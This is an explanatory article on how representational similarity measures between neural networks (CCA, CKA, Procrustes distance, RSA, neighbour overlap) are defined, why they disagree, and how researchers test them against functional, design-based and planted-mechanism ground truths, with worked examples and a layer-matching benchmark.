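# Testing whether similarity scores between neural networks reflect shared function and mechanism

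## What does it mean to validate a similarity score?

A representational similarity measure is a rule for scoring how alike two neural networks are internally. A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer produces a number, its activation, which feeds into the next layer. The last layer produces the output, such as a class label or a guess at the next word. Researchers can compare two networks by their outputs alone, but they often want to know whether the networks reach those outputs in the same way, so they compare activations. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define 53 measures for comparing activations and outputs, and note that little research has systematically tested the activation-based ones.

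Validating a similarity measure means checking its scores against a ground truth, a fact about how alike two networks are that we know independently of the scores.

### Representations and five ways to compare them

A layer's representation is the matrix of its activations on a fixed set of n inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. For example, a thousand images and a layer of 512 units give a 1,000 by 512 matrix. A similarity measure takes two representations, X and Y, of the same inputs in the same order, and returns one number. Some measures return a distance, which is a similarity with its sign reversed.

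The columns of X and Y do not correspond by position, since swapping two units together with their connections does not change a network's behaviour. A measure therefore has to ignore some differences, and the five measures here differ mainly in which ones they ignore. In the formulas, each column of X and Y has its mean subtracted, ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

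Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for a second such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The usual score averages these correlations over p, the number of units in the narrower layer:

CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Rotating, stretching or skewing a representation, or applying any other invertible linear map to it, doesn't change its CCA score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure with this property cannot distinguish between any two representations whose rank equals the number of inputs, which can easily happen when a layer has more units than there are inputs. Two variants of CCA are less invariant. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) first discards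 the directions along which activations vary little, and PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the representation.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. It starts from a table, for each network, of how similar every input is to every other, and computes the normalised overlap of the two tables. In the common linear version the similarity of two inputs is the inner product of their rows, and the whole calculation reduces to

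CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling don't change it, but stretching some directions more than others does.

Procrustes distance turns one representation onto the other as well as it can and measures what is left over:

Procrustes(X, Y) = the minimum of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

It ignores rotation and reflection, and also overall size if one first scales both matrices to the same norm.

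Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It lists the dissimilarities between all n(n−1)/2 pairs of inputs in each network, as two long vectors d(X) and d(Y), and correlates them:

RSA(X, Y) = correlation of d(X) with d(Y)

With Euclidean distances and a correlation of ranks, RSA ignores rotation, rescaling and any distortion that keeps the distances in the same order.

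Neighbour overlap, or mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, finds the k inputs closest to each input i in either network, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and averages the share they have in common:

Overlap(X, Y) = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

It ignores the order of the neighbours and everything about inputs further away. It also leaves the distances to the neighbours unconstrained, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) treats this looseness as an advantage, suggesting that the precise similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter much.

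### Why 0.8 means nothing by itself

Klabunde and colleagues caution in their survey that one typically cannot tell how similar two layers are from a score between its minimum and maximum, such as a CKA of 0.8. Their example is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, where a value of 0.95 looks close to perfect but the vectors are still 18 degrees apart.

Networks with nothing in common can have similarity scores above 0.8. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between unrelated random representations of 200 inputs in 8,192 units, which fell to 0.001 after a correction for bias. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call a raw score "uninterpretable without a baseline". For their baseline, they repeatedly shuffle the rows of one representation, so that its inputs no longer match those of the other,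 and recompute the score each time to form a null distribution. Low scores can also be misleading. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can push CKA towards zero between representations that are, in a precise sense, exactly aligned. A score computed from a finite set of inputs is also generally evidence of similarity only on those inputs.

A null distribution gives the similarity expected by chance, but not how far above chance a score must be to count as high. Huh and colleagues found a nearest-neighbour overlap of at most 0.16 between language models and vision models, using k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 pairs of images and captions. They left open whether 0.16 is strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. Chance overlap for one pair of layers is k/(n−1), or about 0.01, so 0.16 is about sixteen times chance (slightly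 less after allowing for their choice of the best-matching pair of layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance). It also means that, on average, more than eight of an item's ten nearest neighbours differ between the two models. Both descriptions are correct, and choosing between them requires outside knowledge of what usually accompanies an overlap of 0.16.

### What depends on the answer

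Validating similarity scores matters partly because they are used to test whether networks converge. Huh and colleagues argue that as networks grow, even those trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world alike, approaching a shared statistical model of reality. Later work has reached different conclusions with different measures. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, the convergence found with measures that use all pairs of inputs, such as CKA, largely disappeared, while neighbour overlap still showed significant agreement. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the tendency of better language models to align more with vision models weakened as the pool of possible neighbours grew. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that relational structure does converge, globally as well as locally, but that the trend weakens as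 the test requires closer agreement in distances. Resolving these differences requires establishing which property of a network each measure tracks, rather than computing more scores of the same kind.

A stronger form of the claim is that the networks share a mechanism, the sequence of steps by which a network turns an input into its output. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), three small transformers learned the same simple task from different random starts. Their weights were almost unrelated, but each had a three-dimensional subspace of its 64-dimensional hidden state that was necessary and sufficient for its performance, and the three subspaces matched after a change of coordinates. This evidence includes a test of what each subspace does for its network, which a similarity score alone does not provide.

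Validation also matters for a practical reason. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm a network runs, is impractical on large models. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe a shortcut in which researchers show that a small model works in the same way as a large one, then analyse the small one. If the similarity score they rely on tracks something other than mechanism, the analysis may not apply to the large model, and the score won't reveal the error.

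### Three kinds of ground truth

The weakest standard for validating a claim about mechanism is functional similarity, which is how alike two networks are in their outputs or task performance, whatever happens inside them. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, uses the term "grounding by prediction" for treating the difference between two networks' outputs or accuracies as the ground truth. Outputs are easy to obtain and interpret, and comparing them can show that a measure picks up differences that matter for behaviour. But the comparison can't show whether a difference comes from the representation or only from the final classifier that reads it, or whether two networks with matching outputs work alike. Stitching tests internal representations more directly by feeding the output of one network's early layers into another's late layers through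 a small trained connecting map. If the hybrid performs well, the late layers can use what the other network's early layers supply, but this test still measures only performance.

Grounding by design uses known differences in training or construction. Researchers train groups of networks differently, for instance one group on correct labels and another on random labels, and require a similarity measure to give higher scores within a group than between groups. Kornblith and colleagues applied the same idea to depth, requiring a measure to score a layer as more similar to the same layer in a retrained copy of the network than to other layers. The test only compares scores with one another, so researchers don't need to interpret a score of 0.8 on its own. The groups are a ground truth only if the difference in training produced different representations, and researchers need to justify that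 assumption separately. A measure that passes can tell the groups apart, but passing doesn't show which difference the measure detected, since networks trained on random labels may differ from the others in many ways besides their algorithm.

The strongest standard for claims about mechanism is a planted mechanism, an algorithm that researchers deliberately built or trained into a network. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and check the result, and the other two use counting to detect duplicates. They turned each algorithm into 100 transformers with varying architectures and weights. All 600 networks are at least 96 per cent accurate, so accuracy barely distinguishes them, but the algorithm in each is known, so researchers can test whether a similarity measure tracks it. A measure that succeeds on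 hand-built networks with a toy task may not succeed on a large model that learned its own solution. It is also hard to be as certain which algorithm a trained network uses because, as Sun and Toneva note, one circuit can be described by several algorithms and one algorithm can describe several circuits.

### From outputs to layers, but not back

The limits of grounding by prediction follow from an argument in Klabunde and colleagues' survey. If two networks label the same image differently but have the same activations in their last hidden layers, only the final classifier can explain the disagreement. If the classifier is ruled out as the cause, the representations must differ at some layer, though not necessarily the one being compared.

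Two networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study the simplest case, a two-layer linear network that computes W₂W₁x from an input x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from W₁x to QW₁x but leaves every output unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q cancels in the product. If Q stretches one hidden direction a hundredfold, CKA and neighbour overlap may fall steeply, while CCA does not change. Conversely, two networks can share a hidden representation but compute different outputs from it.

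Few people would say the stretched network runs a different algorithm, but the sorting and counting networks run different algorithms and still produce nearly the same outputs. A low score between functionally similar networks may therefore reflect a difference in mechanism or only a change of coordinates, and comparing their outputs is not enough to tell which. The outputs may also agree only because the test inputs are easy, and testing on unusual inputs can reveal further differences.

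Grounding by prediction is therefore an asymmetric test. If a measure scores two networks as nearly identical at every layer but their outputs diverge, it has missed a difference, unless the classifier caused the divergence. But a measure that scores the networks as different may be correct even when their outputs agree.

### Scoring a measure on four networks

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, turned grounding by prediction into a procedure with two requirements. A measure must respond to changes that matter for function (sensitivity) and ignore changes that do not (specificity). To determine which changes matter, they often use a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on a representation to find out what can be read from it.

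This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Network A is the reference, with a probe accuracy of 90 per cent. B had the same training as A but a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. C is a copy of A with about half the directions in its representation deleted, and D is a copy of A with nearly all of them deleted. Three imaginary measures give the following distances from A.

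| Network | Probe accuracy | Gap to A (points) | "Balanced" measure | "Jumpy" measure | "Dull" measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (new seed) | 89% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C (half deleted) | 80% | 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| D (nearly all deleted) | 65% | 25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Spearman's rho | | | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Kendall's tau | | | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The distance to B is each measure's seed baseline, the score between networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training. The jumpy measure lacks specificity because a harmless change of seed moves it more than C's loss of ten points of accuracy does. The dull measure lacks sensitivity because even the distance to D, which has lost 25 points, is below the seed baseline.

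Rank correlation summarizes how well two orderings agree in one number, from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Spearman's rho compares ranks. The accuracy gap gives the order B, C, D, and the jumpy measure gives C, B, D. The ranks differ by 1, 1 and 0, so the squared differences add up to 2, and for three comparisons rho = 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8) = 0.5. Kendall's tau counts pairs. Two of the three pairs are in the same order in both lists and one is not, so tau = (2 − 1)/3. A real test needs far more than three comparisons. Ding and colleagues use the most accurate network as the reference where they can, because a poor network may differ more from other poor networks, which make different mistakes, than from the good ones.

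They do not expect a good measure to reach 1 on real networks, because a representation varies in more ways than a single probe can detect. The balanced measure's perfect score also does not show that A and B use the same mechanism. If B, with its new seed, had learned to count where A sorts, its probe accuracy could still be 89 per cent, the balanced measure would still place it closest to A, and rho would still be 1.

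## Why do measures disagree about the same pair of networks?

Three of the measures defined above can give very different scores to the same two representations, and an example small enough to work by hand shows how. A centred representation can be rotated so that its columns are uncorrelated. The length of each column is then one of the representation's singular values, and its square is proportional to the variance of the activations in that direction.

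Suppose that representation A has 21 such directions. The first has a singular value of 10 and the other twenty have a singular value of 1, so the first accounts for 100/120 of the variance, or 83 per cent. Representation B is a copy of A that keeps the first column and has zeros in the other twenty. The scores are

CKA = 100² / (√10,020 × 100) = √(10,000 / 10,020) ≈ 0.999

Procrustes² = 2 − 2 × 100 / √12,000 ≈ 0.17, after scaling both representations to length 1

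CCA = (1 + 0 + … + 0) / 21 ≈ 0.05

A and B are practically identical under CKA but have almost nothing in common under CCA. Their squared Procrustes distance, which ranges from 0 to 2 after the scaling, is fairly small.

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. Suppose the task is to tell whether an input's value along the seventh direction is positive or negative, and the first direction carries no information about that. A probe could read the answer from A but would do no better than chance on B, and the CKA of 0.999 doesn't reflect that loss. If the task depends only on the first direction, B has lost nothing that matters, and the CCA score is misleading instead.

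### How much weight each direction gets

Ding and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified case, in which two representations have the same singular vectors but different singular values. The inputs are then arranged in the same way along each direction, and only the amount of stretching differs. Call the singular values a₁, a₂, … in one representation and b₁, b₂, … in the other. The three formulas reduce to

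CCA = the share of directions in which aᵢ and bᵢ are both above zero

CKA = Σ aᵢ²bᵢ² / √(Σ aᵢ⁴ × Σ bᵢ⁴)

Procrustes² = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)², after scaling

CCA ignores the singular values because a correlation does not depend on the scale of either variable. Any direction with nonzero variance counts fully, however small that variance is. CKA sums the fourth powers of the singular values, so the first direction of A, which has 83 per cent of the variance, contributes 99.8 per cent of the sum. Procrustes distance sums squared differences between the singular values themselves, so directions with little variance still have some influence.

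Two more altered copies of A show how this affects rankings. One shrinks the twenty small directions to a tenth of their size, and the other gives all 21 directions the same singular value.

| Change to A | CCA | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small directions deleted | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.17 |
| Small directions shrunk to a tenth | 1 | 0.999 | 0.14 |
| All directions made equal | 1 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

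CCA scores the copy with equal directions as a perfect match for A and the copy with deletions as by far the worst match. CKA ranks them in the opposite order. Deleting a direction instead of shrinking it to a tenth changes the CCA score by almost the largest possible amount, but hardly changes CKA or Procrustes distance.

Two real networks rarely have the same singular vectors, so these formulas show tendencies and don't predict scores. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derived a similar result for replacing one principal component (one of the uncorrelated directions) with noise of equal variance. CKA falls by roughly that component's share of the sum of squared variances. Normalized Bures similarity, the cosine form of Procrustes distance, falls by its share of the total variance. For one small direction of A,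 the loss would be 1 part in 10,020 for CKA and 1 part in 120 for normalized Bures similarity. On five sets of recordings from monkey brains, the measured scores followed the predicted curves closely.

Ding and colleagues think the fourth powers help explain why CKA hardly changed when they deleted most of the principal components from BERT, a language model. They suspect that CCA has the opposite weakness and gives too much weight to unimportant components, which is where a new random seed mainly adds noise.

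### When the ranking depends on the measure

Much of the evidence on changed rankings comes from neuroscience, where researchers score artificial networks by their similarity to brain recordings. Cloos and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step over time, on a task that monkeys had performed. The monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. The researchers compared networks with three architectures and three kinds of unit to recordings from two brain areas. Which networks scored as most similar to the brain depended on the measure, and so did whether most networks scored above or below two baselines that the researchers had made by modifying the recordings.

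Soni and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison across several measures, brain datasets and models. According to the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023, since updated), they found inconsistencies within and across models that were large enough to undermine some published conclusions. They also concluded that researchers often choose a measure because it is common in their field or mathematically elegant, rather than because it suits the problem. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) makes a similar criticism of work on benchmarks that rank vision models by brain-likeness, in which papers often give no explicit reason for their choice of measure.

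*How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) compares the rankings on Brain-Score, a large benchmark of this kind, with measures of how closely models match human behaviour. Correlations between neural and behavioural scores were low and sometimes negative. These correlations are weaker evidence about the formulas, because the benchmarks also use different data, and a model may really resemble the visual cortex more than it resembles human judgement.

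To study similarity measures separately from models, Cloos and colleagues started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to raise its similarity to a brain recording on one chosen measure. As they did so, they trained a linear decoder (a probe) to find out how much task information the artificial data contained. They noted the similarity score at which the decoder's accuracy had risen 90 per cent of the way from chance to its accuracy on the real recording.

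On one recording from the prefrontal cortex, that score ranged from under 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. It also varied between recordings for a single measure. An angular Procrustes score of just over 0.5 was enough on the prefrontal recording, but a recording from the frontal eye field required more than 0.8. On the frontal eye field data, CKA and ordinary linear regression could approach 1 while the decoder still fell short of its accuracy on the real recording. Adding cross-validation and a penalty on large weights to the regression did not always prevent this.

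The measures again disagreed because they weight directions differently. In a two-dimensional test case, optimising for Procrustes similarity captured the lower-variance direction early, whereas optimising for CKA captured it only at very high scores. This difference largely disappeared when the two directions had equal variance. Replacing the brain data with random numbers that had the same variances produced nearly the same curves, so the effect does not depend on anything specific to brains.

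These artificial datasets prove that a high score is possible without the task information, but not that trained networks often produce one. Training for a task pushes a network to keep the information the task needs, while optimising noise for CKA does not. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation method may also affect the order in which directions appear.

Different measures sometimes give similar results. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) repeated its analysis of brain regions with other measures. Replacing one kind of correlation in RSA with another gave regional alignment strengths that correlated at 0.99 with the originals. Using CKA gave a correlation of 0.91, but raised the alignment of one high-level visual region and lowered that of early visual areas. The overall pattern was therefore similar, but conclusions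 about those particular areas might depend on the measure.

The choice of inputs can matter even more. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared 27 representations of vowels across 15 languages, using the acoustic organisation of the vowels as an independent standard. Changing which vowel categories they compared, but not how many, changed the gap between two representations by more than twice the size of the effect they were measuring. The ranking of models still remained stable, unlike the ranking of languages.

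### One name, several formulas

Two papers may both report "CCA" or "CKA" but compute different things. In the example above, the CCA formula divides by 21 because B has 21 columns, twenty of them silent. Dropping the silent columns removes no information, but it leaves the narrower layer with one unit, so the formula divides by 1 and the score rises from 0.05 to the maximum of 1.

Scaling also affects the result. The squared Procrustes distance between A and B is 20 without scaling, and doubling every activation in B raises it to 120. If both are first scaled to length 1, the distance is 0.17 with or without the doubling. Some researchers then convert the distance into an angle and the angle into a score from 0 to 1. With the conversion that Cloos and colleagues use, A and B score 0.73, while converting their CKA score in the same way lowers it only from 0.999 to 0.97.

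Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, collected about 100 measures from 14 software packages. In five code repositories alone they found 12 distinct versions of CKA, which differ in three respects:

- the kernel, which is the rule for the similarity of two inputs within one network;
- the estimator, which is the way of computing the overlap of the two tables from a limited number of inputs;
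- the scoring, which either leaves the result as a ratio or turns it into an angle.

They ran the versions on 100 pairs of artificial datasets, each made by adding a known amount of noise to one dataset to produce the other. The score for a single pair varied widely with the version. Some versions differed in whether they reported a ratio or an angle, which is easy to convert, but others differed in ways that no simple rescaling could remove. The datasets had only 40 inputs and 20 units, which probably exaggerates the effect of the estimator, because the usual estimator becomes less biased as inputs are added. But small samples are common in neuroscience, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* warns that the inflated scores for random data described earlier are a risk there too.

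Centring can change a score too, even with three inputs and one unit per network. Suppose the unit in network X has activations of 1, −1 and 0, and the unit in network Y has 1, 1 and −2. These lists are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. For RSA, the squared distances between the three pairs of inputs are 4, 1 and 1 in X and 0, 9 and 9 in Y. The cosine similarity of these two lists of distances is 18/54, or one third. Their correlation, which subtracts each list's mean first, is −1. The same two networks can therefore be scored as unrelated, somewhat similar or exactly opposed, depending on what is subtracted and when.

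*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) gives a two-dimensional example with the same scores of 0 and one third. Williams adds that no arrangement of three points in a plane can score below one third on the uncentred cosine version of RSA. A score of 0.33 on that version may therefore mean that the networks are as different as the measure allows.

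### Measures that are nearly the same

Some of the disagreement disappears with the same preprocessing. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) showed that RSA and CKA, which different research communities had treated as separate tools, largely coincide after one extra step.

RSA gives the same score as linear CKA when it uses squared Euclidean distances, centres the distance tables and compares them with a cosine. Let K be a network's table of inner products between inputs. The squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Centring the table of distances, so that every row and column sums to zero, removes the first two terms, because one is constant along each row and the other along each column. This leaves the centred table of inner products multiplied by −2. That factor cancels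 in the cosine between two such tables, so the result is linear CKA. The proof does not cover the common versions of RSA that correlate ranks.

Because RSA and CKA are related, any agreement between them in the robustness check on brain regions above confirms the result less than agreement between two independent methods would.

Preprocessing can also correct low CKA scores caused by arbitrary duplication and scaling of features in the raw representations. *Contravariance Theory* shows that once preprocessing removes the freedom to duplicate and rescale features, representations that are exactly aligned in its sense receive a perfect CKA score.

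A wider connection comes from Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They begin with a target, which is any list of numbers with one entry per input. For each network they find the weighted sum of its units that best matches the target, subject to a penalty, and then measure how well the two resulting readouts agree. Averaging this agreement over random targets, and normalising it, gives a similarity score. The penalty has two parts:

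penalty = a × (average squared output of the readout) + b × (sum of its squared weights)

The score is linear CKA when a = 0 and a form of CCA that uses squared correlations when b = 0. Other settings give less common measures, such as the GULP distance, which combines both parts.

This explains the fourth powers more intuitively. Reading a faint direction requires large weights to amplify it. If large weights are penalized, the readout mostly uses the strong directions, and if they are not, it uses all directions equally. Gradually adding this penalty to the CCA version raises the score for A and B. With a fixed at 1 and b measured in the same units as the squared singular values, the score is about 0.22 at b = 0, 0.40 at b = 1, 0.91 at b = 10 and 0.996 at b = 100. (It starts at 0.22 rather than 0.05 because this version divides by √21 instead of 21.) CKA and CCA are thus two ends of one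 scale, and they disagree about A and B because they differ in how strongly they penalize the large weights needed to read a weak signal.

Harvey and colleagues prove that Procrustes distance, which is not on this scale, limits the scores that are. If the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised representations is small, the average difference between their readouts is too. The reverse holds only when the two tables of similarities differ in few dimensions, because small differences across many dimensions can add up to a large Procrustes distance yet barely affect the average difference between readouts. Cloos and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they optimised angular Procrustes score and CKA together towards chosen values on a brain recording. A high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA could occur with a low angular Procrustes score.

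The decoding result gives these measures a limited functional meaning, because it concerns only linear readouts and averages over arbitrary targets, most of which no network would ever need. In the example, the readouts from A and B agree for a target along the first direction, but the readout from B is zero everywhere for a target along the seventh. The average hides this difference, so Harvey and colleagues suggest choosing particular targets when a comparison has a specific purpose.

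### Error, or a different question?

The mathematics suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the measures capture different properties. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Williams distinguishes two questions that researchers often conflate. A regression score measures whether one system carries enough information to reconstruct the other, and a geometric score measures whether the two organise their information in the same way. Regression scores depend on the direction of the comparison. In one example, system A predicts system B perfectly, but B predicts only 83 per cent of the variance in A. A geometric score is the same in both directions. Williams recommends reporting several measures because he thinks no single one can capture similarity between systems as complex as brains.

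Reporting several measures shows the disagreement but does not settle which differences should count. Klabunde and colleagues describe an older dispute on this point in their survey. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA, argued that a measure should ignore any invertible linear map, because the next layer could undo it without changing the network's behaviour. Kornblith and colleagues objected that such maps affect training, and that rotations and reflections are a better choice of what to ignore.

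Both arguments are reasonable, but they address different questions. The first is about what a later layer could in principle recover, and by that standard the copy of A with equal directions is as good as the original. The second is about what networks tend to learn and use in practice, where the strength of a signal may matter. The dispute over whether large models converge has a similar source, since measures of local neighbourhoods and measures of overall geometry can disagree about the same models and both be right.

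Some disagreements reveal errors. Two programs that compute linear CKA with the same estimator should return the same number, and a biased estimator that finds similarity between random matrices is wrong on any interpretation. The remaining disagreements cannot all be treated as differences of perspective, because researchers usually go beyond describing geometry and use the score to claim that two networks retain the same useful information or work in the same way. Whether A and B support the same task has a definite answer once the task is specified, so 0.999 and 0.05 cannot both be good guides to it.

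## Can a score find the matching layer in a network trained from another seed?

Layer position offers a simple ground truth for choosing between measures that disagree. The requirement of Kornblith and colleagues, that a layer should be most similar to its counterpart in a retrained copy of the network, leads to a test with four steps:

1. Train several networks with the same architecture on the same data, each from a different seed.
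2. Take one layer of one network and score it against every layer of another.
3. Count a success if the highest score belongs to the layer at the same depth.
4. Repeat for every layer and every pair of networks, and report the percentage of successes.

Picking the best of several layers inflates the top score, but the test only uses which layer came top.

Kornblith and colleagues ran the test on ten small convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detectors at every position in an image. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each network had ten layers, but the researchers excluded the last, which outputs the class scores. That left nine candidates for each match, so guessing would succeed 11 per cent of the time.

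| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel of width 0.8 | 99.3% |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel of width 0.4 | 99.1% |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel of width 0.2 | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without normalisation | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
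| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

Comparing each of ten nine-layer networks with the other nine gives 810 layers to match, and linear CKA missed about six. CKA can also use a Gaussian kernel, which treats two inputs as similar only if they are close together. Its width is a fraction of the median distance between inputs. The narrowest Gaussian kernel, which depends most on near neighbours, did worst of the widths tested. Kornblith and colleagues also tested linear regression, whose score depends on the direction of the comparison, so they added the scores for the two directions.

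The score without normalisation is low because the unnormalised form of CKA is only its numerator, ‖YᵀX‖², which grows with the size of the activations in Y. A candidate layer with a CKA of 0.5 can therefore rank above one with a CKA of 0.9 if its activations are large enough, and a layer with very large activations may rank first in almost every comparison.

### Why CCA fails on convolutional networks

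CCA cannot tell very wide layers apart, as an example with three inputs and three units shows. If the activations of two layers, X and Y, are both invertible 3 by 3 matrices, then A = X⁻¹Y is an invertible linear map that turns X into Y exactly, and such maps don't change the CCA score. Every candidate layer with at least as many units as there are inputs can get a perfect score, so the scores give no basis for choosing between them.

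Chance can raise a wide layer's score even before the layer reaches that limit. The first layer of these networks has 16 channels, which makes 16,384 units if each position in a 32 by 32 image counts separately. Comparing it with an unrelated narrower layer on the 50,000 training images gives an expected mean squared correlation of about 16,384/50,000, or 0.33, by chance alone. The last of the nine layers has 64 units, so the expected value for two unrelated layers of that size is about 0.001. Chance therefore raises the scores of wide layers much more than the score of a narrow layer's true match, which helps explain how a measure can do worse than guessing.

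SVCCA should reduce the problem by discarding some directions, but Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs and could not recover the order of the layers with any of them.

### A closer contest on transformers

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German. They compared the 12 sublayers of each encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, at four points within a sublayer. Guessing would succeed about 8 per cent of the time. These are the results for five of the ten measures:

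| Measure | After layer normalisation | After rescaling | After the main operation | After the skip connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| PWCCA | 88.5% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear regression | 78.1% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel of width 0.4 | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |

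Every measure did far better than chance, and CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. All layers of these transformers have the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens (words or parts of words), so no layer had a built-in advantage. CKA's large lead over CCA on convolutional networks is therefore probably due more to unequal widths and too few inputs than to a general advantage of CKA.

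The rescaling step multiplies each unit by its own learned factor. This is an invertible linear map, so it cannot change the CCA score, but it raised the accuracy of linear CKA from 78.6 to 95.6 per cent. Networks trained from different seeds apparently learn similar scales at the same depth, which helps CKA match their layers.

### Does equal depth mean equal role?

The test assumes that layers at the same depth do the same job and that layers at different depths do different jobs. This assumption suited the convolutional networks in the main test, because each layer replaced its input. Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so each layer only changes its input. If the change is a tenth as long as the input vector and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the input and the sum is 0.995. The measure then has to distinguish near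 copies, which may be why linear CKA and linear regression did worst after the skip connection.

Neighbouring layers can also have nearly interchangeable effects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer of a transformer except the first barely worsened its predictions. Earlier work found the same tolerance of deletion in image networks with skip connections, but not in convolutional networks without them. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in large language models. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their prediction accuracy without retraining.

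*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) tested substitution by copying one layer's weights into another layer's place. In GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 24 layers, this hardly changed the predicted next words for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs. The average KL divergence, which measures the change in the predicted probabilities, was below 0.10 for these pairs and 2.60 for the first pair. If layer 11 can stand in for layer 12, it seems harsh for the layer-matching test to count a match with layer 11 as a complete failure, the same as a match with layer 1. The ReSi benchmark includes a less strict test, which only requires similarity to fall as layers get further apart.

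Similar representations don't guarantee that a layer is redundant, however. Garcia used several methods to choose a layer to delete from another language model, Qwen3-8B. Deleting the layer chosen using CKA raised perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 9.6 per cent. Another method, which involved swapping two layers and measuring the change in output, led to a different choice, and deleting that layer raised perplexity by only 2.5 per cent.

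### Blocks of near-identical layers

Layers at different depths can be very similar over long stretches of a network. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a convolutional network eight times and found that more than half of the resulting layers closely resembled the last one. Probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through, and the deeper network was less accurate than the original (91.3 per cent compared with 93.9 per cent).

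Similar stretches appear without deliberate repetition. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) used CKA to compare every pair of layers within image networks of varying width and depth. Wide or deep networks had a "block structure", a long run of layers with very similar representations. It appeared when a network was large relative to its training set, so training on less data produced it in narrower networks too. It also appeared in networks without skip connections.

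Inside a block, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance. CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, so it mostly measures whether two layers share that component. Removing the component almost eliminated the block. Probe accuracy rose little from one layer of a block to the next, and the researchers could delete some of these layers with little loss of accuracy. Each layer still applied a nonlinear transformation to its input, despite the high similarity scores.

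Networks with different seeds all developed a block of layers that had similar representations despite their different depths, but these representations were highly dissimilar between networks, even at the same depth. Inside the blocks, depth therefore fails as a ground truth for which layers match. Outside the blocks, layers did correspond across seeds, and across architectures at roughly the same proportion of total depth.

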